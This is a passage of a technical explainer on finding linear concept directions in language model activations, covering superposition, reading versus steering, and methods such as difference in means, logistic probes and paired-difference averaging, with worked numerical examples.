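# Finding linear concept directions in the layers of language models

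## What a concept direction is

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers in successive layers. The numbers mean little individually, but many concepts, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a review is favourable, appear in the lists as directions. The further a list lies along a certain direction, the more of the concept is present. A concept direction is a unit vector (an arrow of length 1) in the space of one layer's numbers that researchers take to stand for such a concept. They use it to describe what a model is representing partway through a text, and sometimes to change what the model writes next.

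### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of the later work on their internals uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer takes a linear function of the stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, so the vector at "slept"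 in "the dogs slept" can come to encode that the subject is plural. After the last layer, a final linear step turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token position at one layer. A text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations in a model with 32 layers. Each activation has d entries, where d is its dimension and ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

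Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, which is a reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in individual entries. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, and the model would behave identically even though every entry of every activation had changed. So there is no particular reason for the 1,017th entry to stand for anything. A direction that represents a concept rotates along with the activations, so it still represents that concept afterward.

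### Lengths, dot products and projections

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and were (4, −3) at the token "dog" and (7, 1) at the token "dogs". The arithmetic is the same with four thousand entries. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives (3, 4). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing (3, 4) by its length gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction and has length 1.

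The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For "dogs" this gives v·(7, 1) = 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, and for "dog" it gives v·(4, −3) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Because v has length 1, the dot product is also the projection, which is how far the activation extends in the direction of v. If v were the plural direction of this tiny model, 5 and 0 would measure how plural the two tokens are.

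The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It compares only their directions, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The activation (7, 1) has length √50, about 7.07, so its cosine similarity with v is 5/7.07, or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The activation for "dog" is perpendicular to v, so its cosine similarity with v is 0.

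(One pair of words proves very little, of course. The difference between "dog" and "dogs" contains everything that separates those two tokens, and plurality is only part of it.)

### The linear representation hypothesis

Anyone can subtract two vectors. Whether the result means something depends on how models arrange concepts, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they represent concepts as directions that add together and scale with intensity. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), split the claim into two parts. Composition as addition means that when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors: the word "feedback" in an informal piece of writing gives a feedback vector plus an informal-style vector. Intensity as scaling means that the vector grows with the strength of the concept, or perhaps with the model's confidence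 in it. A text that is probably but not certainly about Monday gets a shorter Monday vector. As a formula,

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

where h is the activation, each v is a concept's direction and each x is the amount of that concept.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the amounts x are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the last step, from amounts to activation, is linear. A model may need many layers to detect that a review is sarcastic, but under the hypothesis, the activation then contains the result as a quantity along a direction.

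Olah also separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, which earlier writing had treated as the same. A concept such as the day of the week might occupy a plane, with each day as its own ray from the origin, and still add and scale properly. Olah thought most interpretability work could accommodate such concepts with little change, but that the field would have to start over if features didn't add and scale.

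One decent reason to expect linearity is that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction. A nonlinear code would take more layers to unpack. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) calls this argument largely speculative. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) offers some empirical support. It found a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones were on similar bridges and other landmarks. Activation strength seems to track the intensity of the concept, but the paper also lists more mundane explanations, including interference from overlapping directions and flaws in the method that found the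 direction.

Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which models represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. The strong form already looks false, given two findings. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models represent the days of the week in a circle, which they reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, steered a model towards four different tasks by applying a single direction at four strengths.

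By contrast, no counterexample can refute the weak form, as Lee and colleagues complain, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". They propose stating each claim for a particular model, location in the model, concept and dataset. The exact choice of concept can matter a great deal. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a small model of the board game Othello distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but those trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes a similar point, calling the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family" (2026). In practice, a direction for sentiment at layer 15 of one model is evidence about sentiment at that layer of that model. Most methods built on directions need no more than that,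 as long as researchers check each concept separately.

### Superposition

A d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a model with d = 4,096 can surely use more than 4,096 concepts. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed small networks doing this. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how often each feature was present. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions in each pair. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners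 of a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Two dimensions are cramped, and high-dimensional space is far roomier than intuition suggests. Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with every entry equal to plus or minus 1/√d. Their dot product is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving something of the order of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is about 0.016, or within a degree of perpendicular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument for how many such vectors can coexist. A set of m directions with every pairwise cosine similarity below μ in size certainly exists whenever

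m² · exp(−dμ²/2) < 1.

For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1 (no two directions closer than about 84 degrees), the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimension to 8,192 squares the count, to roughly 780 million. Keeping d at 4,096 but allowing overlaps of μ = 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be higher.

Superposition causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other concept present. Suppose that 20 other concepts are active at strength 1, each overlapping the measured direction by 0.1. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the error is 2, twice what the measured concept would contribute at strength 1. Random overlaps in 4,096 dimensions would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.07. In both cases the error grows with the number of concepts active at once, so superposition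 needs sparsity, which means that any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts the model can represent.

Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k of m concepts are active together, a dimension of order k² log m is enough to read all m with dot products, and that a much smaller dimension is not. A nonlinear method needs a dimension of only about k log(m/k). In both cases, the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, but much faster with the number active together.

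None of this proves that a real model contains a definite set of directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, looked for evidence of such a set in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn a set of directions without labels) at a range of sizes. About 70% of the directions they found at a size of roughly 4,000 reappeared at every larger size, up to 131,072. This would be unlikely if the directions were accidents of a particular training run. The result is good evidence that embedding models contain a definite set of directions, and somewhat weaker evidence that the middle layers of a model that writes text do too.

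### Reading and steering

A direction can be used for reading or steering. Reading measures how much of a concept is present by computing the projection v·h. Steering changes the model's behaviour while it runs by replacing h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the concept. The later layers then compute from the altered vector. In the two-dimensional example, adding 5v to the activation for "dog" gives (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1), which is the activation for "dogs".

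For a unit vector, steering by α raises the reading by α, whatever it was before. Adding 5v to "dogs", which was already plural, gives a reading of 10, which perhaps no ordinary text produces. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of any fixed α, which is too weak for some inputs and pushes the activations of others out of their natural range, which may make the text incoherent. Steering along one direction also changes the reading on any direction that overlaps with it. If the overlap is 0.1, a push of 10 along one direction raises the reading on the other by 1.

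The best direction for reading a concept is generally not the best one for steering. Garg and colleagues give each concept a representation vector, which the model adds when the concept is present, and a probe vector, which recovers the amount. Their example uses the concepts "cat" and "happy"; the numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for each unit of cat and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of happy. A text with 2 units of cat and 1 of happy then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the cat representation vector gives 2.6, which is too high because the happy vector contributes 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the happy vector, so it gives the correct amount of cat, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

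To steer with either vector, we add it to an activation. Adding the representation vector (1, 0) raises cat by 1 and leaves happy unchanged. Adding the probe vector raises cat by about 1.56 and lowers happy by about 0.94. The probe vector lowers happy because it points partly away from happiness, which is also why it measures cat well. Garg and colleagues proved that the two vectors for one concept can be almost perpendicular, though they must point in similar directions if both have lengths near 1 and the readings are accurate. Kiho Park and colleagues (2024) found a way to redefine the dot product that unifies measuring and intervening, but Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only a model's last layer, while experimenters mostly get their best results in the middle layers.

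A direction can also read well but steer badly simply because the model doesn't use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether one can decode a concept from an activation and whether the later layers rely on it to produce the output. A good reading shows only that the concept can be decoded, so finding out whether the later layers rely on it requires intervening and observing what changes.

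### Where the idea came from

The idea began with word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", was closest to "Queen". In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) got from "Madrid" to "Paris" by subtracting "Spain" and adding "France". The method was less general than these examples suggest. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to the layers of a network. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's output without altering the network. In one of their image classifiers, the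 probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end. The 2022 work on toy models made the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" popular; Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using it that year and 447 in 2025. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) then treated reading and control as two halves of one subject. They took differences between the activations of paired prompts, extracted the main direction of those differences, and used it both to score a language model's internal states and to alter them.

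### The order of the work

Work with concept directions now follows a fairly settled order. A researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and computes a direction from their activations. The result differs at every layer, so the researcher must then choose a layer or combine several. Labelled examples supply one concept at a time. To get thousands, researchers derive directions from the model's vocabulary, or learn a dictionary of directions without labels and then work out what each one represents. The named directions form a concept inventory, which lets researchers write an activation as a weighted sum of a few named concepts. Researchers then use the directions to steer the model, test whether each one represents the concept it is named for, and search for concepts that the whole set misses.

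## Computing a direction from labelled examples

To find a direction for sentiment in restaurant reviews, a researcher needs reviews that contain the concept, reviews that don't, and a rule for computing one vector from the model's activations on both sets. The common rules take only a few lines of code. Preparing the examples correctly takes longer, and a mistake in them may well make the direction worse than a poor choice of rule would.

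### Choosing and matching the texts

The concept needs a definition that lets two people label the same text the same way. For example, "the writer would go back to the restaurant" is easier to apply than "positive". Keywords are a poor substitute for labels. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) point out that a sentence containing "green" could be about a traffic light rather than the environment. They worked with sentences from company reports and news that three experts had labelled, 2,000 for each of three topics.

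The definition must also specify what the concept is contrasted with. Subtracting activations for rude replies from those for kind ones gives a direction from rude to kind, so its negative points towards rudeness. If neutral replies are used instead of rude ones, the negative need not lead to rudeness.

The examples should then differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else. The linear representation hypothesis makes the reason precise. If each activation is a sum of concept vectors, then the average activation of the examples with the concept, minus the average of those without it, is

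Δμ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aⱼ is how much more of concept j the first set contains on average. Any concept that differs between the two sets contributes to the result. Suppose the favourable reviews contain 2 more units of sentiment but also 1 more unit of formality, and the two directions are perpendicular. The computed direction is then about 27 degrees away from sentiment. A hundred times as many reviews of the same kind would leave it 27 degrees away, because more data removes only random error.

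Researchers match examples on topic, length and style. For instance, "The soup was hot and the waiter was kind" and "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" are a reasonably well-matched pair. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matched for length, topic and syntax. When the two examples in a pair have to differ in some other feature, which example has that feature should vary from pair to pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in, such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week, and recorded the activation at the answer's letter. If the impatient answer were always B, the direction for impatience would partly represent the letter B.

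Some confounds are much harder to spot. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, computed directions from several kinds of example. Any of these directions could reasonably have been named "risk-taking", but their effects differed. The researchers added each direction to four chat models, which then played two games of risk and answered two questionnaires. Directions from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" often changed both the play and the answers. But that instruction is about quantity as well as risk, and when the researchers removed directions for surface cues of this kind from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on play remained. Directions from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none. Directions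 from the models' own choices in the games changed the play in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on the answers.

### From texts to a tested direction

The next step is to run every text through the model and store its activations at a chosen layer. Most methods need one vector per text, not one per token. The usual choices are the average over all tokens and the activation at the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole text. A third is the largest value of each vector entry over all tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token separated its examples better than the largest values did, for both sentiment and truthfulness in three models. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best results from the last token on environmental sentences, but from the largest values on social and governance ones. It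 seems worth trying more than one of these methods.

The researcher then computes a vector by one of the rules described below and divides it by its length. The original length is worth recording because the scale of activations varies greatly between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average variance of one entry within a class was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding 1 to an entry therefore shifts it by ten standard deviations in the LLaMA model and by roughly a seventieth of a standard deviation in the Gemma model.

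Finally, the researcher tests the direction on examples that were not used to compute it. They project each held-out activation onto the direction and predict that the concept is present if the result is above a threshold, often the midpoint between the two class averages. The threshold and any scaling factors must also come from the training examples alone. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. If several texts answer the same question, they should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the direction identifies the question.

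A good held-out score can still come from vocabulary. Hazenoot and colleagues compared their classifiers with one that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs. On environmental sentences, the best classifier on activations was right 95.1% of the time and the word counts 88.3%. On governance sentences the figures were 86.3% and 85.6%, so the activations added less than a point. Without that baseline, 86% would have looked like decent evidence of a governance direction. (Whether a direction keeps working on different kinds of text is a separate matter, and needs separate tests.)

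### Generating examples from a description

Most character traits have no labelled data, and writing hundreds of pairs by hand for each one is slow. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this step in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and many researchers have since reused their pipeline with small changes.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) applied it to empathy, among other traits. The language model Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), with one prompt in each pair encouraging empathy and the other discouraging it. It also wrote questions about situations in which a reply could be more or less empathetic. The target model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered every question under every prompt, producing 400 responses. Each response was then rated for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the encouraging prompts that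 scored above 50 and responses to the discouraging prompts that scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

The original recipe was about half that size. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Steering at the Source* as using five pairs of prompts and 20 questions to produce 200 responses per trait. They tested the resulting vectors on 20 further questions. *Persona Matters* (2026) also had the judge score each response for coherence and discarded those below 50 to keep garbled text out of the averages.

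The filter matters because models don't always follow the prompt. If half of the responses to an "empathetic" prompt are ordinary replies, their average lies only about halfway towards empathy, and other differences between the two sets of prompts make up more of the difference between the two averages. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found the filter essential for models early in training, which often write incoherent text. Such models also can't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and asked the model what Alex would do in some situation. Dialogues and stories about Alex also gave usable directions. For a malicious persona, directions from the three formats raised the average trait score by 10 to 13 points out of 100, and each also worked to some extent in the other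 two formats.

The pipeline scales easily to many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran it on 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic", and kept a trait only if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used the same 240 questions for every trait, spread over opinion, ethics, technical explanation and everyday advice so that no one subject dominated. Which model writes the prompts doesn't seem to matter much. *PERSONA* (2026) tried several others, including small open ones, and its vectors remained effective.

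The judge is a greater concern, because the direction depends on how one language model described the trait and how another classified examples of it. If the same judge filters the examples and later scores the steered model, its mistakes affect both the direction and the test of it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and a second judge, and found good agreement. The examples also cover a narrow context, since the responses usually come from a chat model in its default role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait directions with the model prompted to play other characters, and got materially different directions for the same trait, such as assertiveness.

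### Difference in means

The simplest rule, and the one the persona pipeline uses, is to subtract one average from the other. If μ₁ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept and μ₀ the mean of those without it, then

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ and v = Δμ / ‖Δμ‖,

where ‖Δμ‖ is the length of Δμ. There is nothing to train or tune. The rule assumes that the presence of the concept adds roughly the same vector to every activation, and that everything else averages out between the two sets. It doesn't assume that the activations follow any particular distribution.

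The difference in means fails when the second assumption is false, as with the formal reviews above, and when a concept takes opposite forms. Consider "expresses a strong opinion", with rave and savage reviews as positive examples and lukewarm reviews as negative ones. The rave and savage reviews lie far out on opposite sides of the sentiment direction, so they cancel when averaged. If the model had no separate direction for strength of opinion, the difference in means would be close to zero. No other single direction would separate the classes well either, so a more complex method for finding one would not help. A few unusual examples with very large activations can also dominate an average. And because the method ignores how widely each class spreads, it can produce a direction along which the averages are far apart but the classes still overlap heavily.

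### Logistic regression

A linear probe takes that spread into account. The usual kind is logistic regression, which models the probability that an activation h contains the concept as

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the number b to make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of w. The concept direction is w divided by its length.

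The formula assumes that each step along w changes the log-odds of the concept by the same amount. This holds exactly if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of every entry and how the entries vary together. In that case, the ideal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

which is also the formula for Fisher's linear discriminant, an older classifier. If the entries are uncorrelated, this simply divides each entry of the difference in means by its variance, so noisy entries count for less. Correlated entries complicate things, because the probe can then put weight on an entry that has nothing to do with the concept in order to cancel noise in one that does. The earlier probe vector for "cat", which pointed partly away from "happy", was an example.

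The main practical danger is overfitting. With 4,096 dimensions and only 500 training examples, some hyperplane will almost certainly separate the examples perfectly however they are labelled, even at random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the direction represents the concept. Without a penalty on the weights, they also grow without limit, and as Sadeghi and Becker note, the direction tends towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the two sets of training examples. That direction depends mostly on the few examples nearest the boundary. A strong penalty reduces overfitting. Hazenoot and colleagues used one, perhaps for this reason, and their probes were more accurate than recursive feature machines, a nonlinear alternative.

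Logistic regression and the difference in means often give similar directions when the classes are well separated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged over layers. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

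### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries. Activations without the concept have mean (0, 0), and those with it have mean (1, 1). Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The classes are equally common.

The difference in means is (1, 1). Dividing each entry by its variance gives the direction of the best linear classifier, (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 1.25/(1.414 × 1.031) = 0.857, so they are about 31 degrees apart.

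We can classify with (1, 1) by projecting the activations onto it, without normalising it, since its length doesn't affect the accuracy. The class averages are 0 and 2, and the variance within each class is 1 + 4 = 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24. The midpoint threshold is 1, which is 0.45 standard deviations from either average. Under a normal distribution, 67% of each class falls on the correct side.

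Along the direction (1, 0.25), the class averages are 0 and 1.25. The variance within each class is 1 + 0.25² × 4 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is 1.12. The averages are closer together than before, but the spread has shrunk by more. The threshold of 0.625 is 0.56 standard deviations from each average, so 71% of each class falls on the correct side.

So (1, 0.25) is better for reading. For steering, adding (1, 1) to every activation that lacks the concept moves their average from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Since the two classes have the same spread, the results are distributed exactly like activations that contain the concept, and no other vector achieves this. A push of the same length along (1, 0.25) moves the average to about (1.37, 0.34), which is too far in the first entry and only a third of the way in the second. The classifier gives the second entry little weight because it is noisy, but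 the concept changes that entry just as much as the first, and later layers may well use it.

The difference in means isn't always the better direction to add. Suppose the second entry encodes the length of the text, and the examples with the concept happened to be longer. Adding (1, 1) would then make the model behave as if the text were longer, while adding (1, 0.25) would do so much less. The argument for adding the difference in means therefore depends on how well the examples with and without the concept are matched in other respects.

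You can also recover the difference in means from the classifier. Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014, for brain recordings, that multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of all the data gives the pattern that the concept produces in the data. In the example, the covariance matrix of both classes together has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 4.25), because the gap between the class means adds 0.25 to every entry. Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, 0.25) gives (1.3125, 1.3125), which points along (1, 1).

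Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real models behave like this. They computed a whole range of directions between the two extremes, using

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix, so that λ adds the same amount to every variance. A very large λ drowns out the differences between the variances and gives the difference in means. A small one gives something close to the discriminant (though λ can't be exactly zero in practice, because there are too few examples to estimate Σ well enough to invert it). In the two-dimensional example, setting λ to the average variance of 2.5 gives (1, 0.54), which classifies 70% correctly.

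For both sentiment and truthfulness in all three models, the best direction for reading had λ near the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. The best directions for steering had λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance and were much closer to the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best direction for reading steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had a larger effect than either, 27–56% larger than that of the difference in means. But they had computed the sentiment directions from texts that differed from the prompts they steered. When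 they used matching texts, the in-between direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but less clear-cut result for trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B. On Amazon reviews, steering with the difference in means raised the share of outputs with the intended property by 38 percentage points, compared with 18 for a linear probe. Over six concepts, the difference in means did better than the probe on four, tied on one and did worse by 2 points on one. That 2-point gap amounts to a single prompt, because each concept had only 50 test prompts.

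### The first principal component of paired differences

The representation engineering method of Zou and colleagues needs examples in pairs. For pair i, let δᵢ be the activation of the example with the concept minus that of the example without it. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises

(v·δ₁)² + (v·δ₂)² + … + (v·δₙ)²,

so it is the axis along which the differences extend furthest. Standard software subtracts the average from the data before computing principal components, which would be a mistake here if every difference ran from "without" to "with". The average difference is the difference in means, so subtracting it would remove most of what the method is looking for. Reversing a random half of the differences avoids the problem, because their average is then close to zero.

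Using the first principal component of the differences assumes that the concept accounts for the largest differences within pairs. Suppose four pairs have the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). The concept always adds 1 to the first entry, while something irrelevant, perhaps the length of the text, changes the second entry by 3 or −3. The average difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept, because the positive and negative changes in the second entry cancel. Their squares don't cancel. The sum of squares is 4 along the first axis and 36 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the concept.

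Squaring also discards the sign, so if v maximises the sum, −v does too, and the formula doesn't indicate which one points towards the concept. Researchers have to use the labels to decide, for instance by checking that examples with the concept have higher projections on average.

In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) found both kinds of failure in LLaMA-2-7B. They computed directions from lists of word pairs and added them when the model was about to write "king". The principal component for male-to-female made "queen" less likely, and the one for lowercase-to-uppercase made "King" less likely. Reversing the signs would presumably have fixed both. The component for French-to-Spanish should have had no effect on capitalization, but it made "King" more likely, and reversing it would only have pushed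 the model towards lowercase.

An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require labels for which member of each pair contains the concept until the last step, which sets the sign. This could help when a researcher knows that two texts differ in some respect but not which one contains the concept. When reliable labels are available, there seems little reason to prefer the method to an average.

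### Averaging normalised differences

Nguyen and Leng proposed an alternative called SAND, for Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences. It also starts from paired differences, but divides each by its own length before adding them up:

v ∝ δ₁/‖δ₁‖ + δ₂/‖δ₂‖ + … + δₙ/‖δₙ‖.

Normalising each difference to length 1 before summing means that only its direction matters. Suppose three pairs have the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Their plain sum is (2, 10), which is 79 degrees away from the direction two of the pairs share. With normalising, the sum is (2, 1), which is 27 degrees away.

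The justification comes from a statistical model. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and the von Mises–Fisher distribution is roughly the equivalent of a normal distribution there. Its density at a point x is

f(x) = c(κ) · exp(κ μ·x),

where μ is the central direction, κ sets how tightly the points cluster around it, and c(κ) makes the total probability 1. Suppose that the normalised differences are independent draws from this distribution and that μ is the concept direction. The log-likelihood of the data is then a constant plus κ times the dot product of μ with the sum of the draws. This is largest when μ points the same way as the sum, so SAND is the maximum likelihood estimate.

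The distribution has a single peak and spreads equally in all directions around it, but real differences may well not follow this pattern. If half of the pairs express politeness through formal wording and half through friendliness, the differences form two clusters, and the estimate lies between them, where there may be no examples. Normalising also does not help with a confound that all the pairs share.

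Nguyen and Leng also tried a version that measures the length of each difference after a linear transformation based on the model's vocabulary. In their experiments, both versions of SAND gave nearly the same directions as the ordinary difference in means, especially from the middle layers onwards, even with only six pairs. This makes sense if the differences all have similar lengths, since dividing them by nearly the same number barely changes the direction of their mean. The principal component differed more from the other directions.

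Averaging the normalised differences reportedly gave better benchmark results than using the principal component. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 59.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, and from 69.8% to 71.1% for the 70-billion one. The comparisons don't include the difference in means, so they are evidence for averaging the differences but not for normalising them first. Normalising takes little computation and stops a few enormous differences from dominating the average, but I would not expect it to help much otherwise.

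### How many examples, and whether to pair them

Published studies have used anywhere from a handful of example pairs to thousands. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) computed directions for getting damaged reasoning models to finish their answers, and found that 50 examples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set. On one coding benchmark, one model finished 53–58% of its answers with any of these sizes, compared with 34% without steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used 250 pairs, chosen after testing how quickly its vectors converged.

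A short calculation shows what more examples achieve for the difference in means. With n independent examples in each class and the same covariance matrix Σ in both, the random error in the estimate has an average squared length of 2T/n, where T is the sum of the variances of all the entries. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true difference is roughly

‖Δμ‖ / √(‖Δμ‖² + 2T/n).

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each, and a true difference of length 10 between the class means, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about 0.62 with 50 examples per class, 0.87 with 250 and 0.96 with 1,000. The error with 50 examples is large, but it is scattered over thousands of dimensions and may have little consistent effect on what the model writes. That could be why 50 examples are sometimes enough for steering.

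The same error makes the estimate too long. In this example, its length is about 16 with 50 examples per class and 10.4 with 1,000. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the raw difference between the averages shrinking and steering improving as the number of examples grew. Choosing among sets of examples by looking for the largest difference would therefore be a mistake. Linear probes generally need more examples than averages do, or a stronger penalty, because they also have to learn how the entries vary together.

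The difference in means is the same whether or not the examples come in pairs. Suppose two positive examples have readings of 5 and 9, and two negative ones have readings of 1 and 3. Pairing them one way gives differences of 4 and 6, and pairing them the other way gives 2 and 8. Both sets of differences average 5, which is also the difference between the positive average of 7 and the negative average of 2. Researchers can therefore use ordinary unpaired collections with labels, such as online reviews with star ratings. Principal components and SAND depend on the pairing because they treat each difference separately before combining them.

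Writing the examples as matched pairs reduces noise. Two reviews of the same meal share a topic, a length and much of their wording, and whatever they share cancels in the subtraction. If three quarters of the variance is common to both members of a pair, the squared error falls to a quarter, so 50 pairs are as accurate as 200 unrelated examples in each class.

Pairs also let researchers check how consistent the direction is across examples. *Understanding Unreliability* measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. If the similarities are high and close together, a single direction describes the concept well in all the examples. Low similarities may mean that the examples mix several concepts, but they can also come from noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example above, noise alone would lower the similarity between the true direction and a single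 difference between unrelated texts to about 0.11. If noise is the cause, better-matched pairs would raise the similarities. If the similarities stay low with such pairs, researchers should probably reconsider the definition of the concept.

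## Choosing a layer and combining layers

Researchers can compute a direction for the same concept at each layer of a model, and the results differ. They either pick one layer or use several together. They must also decide which token's activation to use, which can matter more than the layer or the rule for computing the direction.

### Why each layer has its own direction

Every layer adds to the residual stream and so changes the activation at each token. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, split what a layer adds into the output of each attention head (one of several units that carry information between tokens in parallel) and the output of the layer's feed-forward part. Averages preserve sums, so the difference in means at layer ℓ is

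Δμ(ℓ) = Δμ(ℓ − 1) + c(ℓ),

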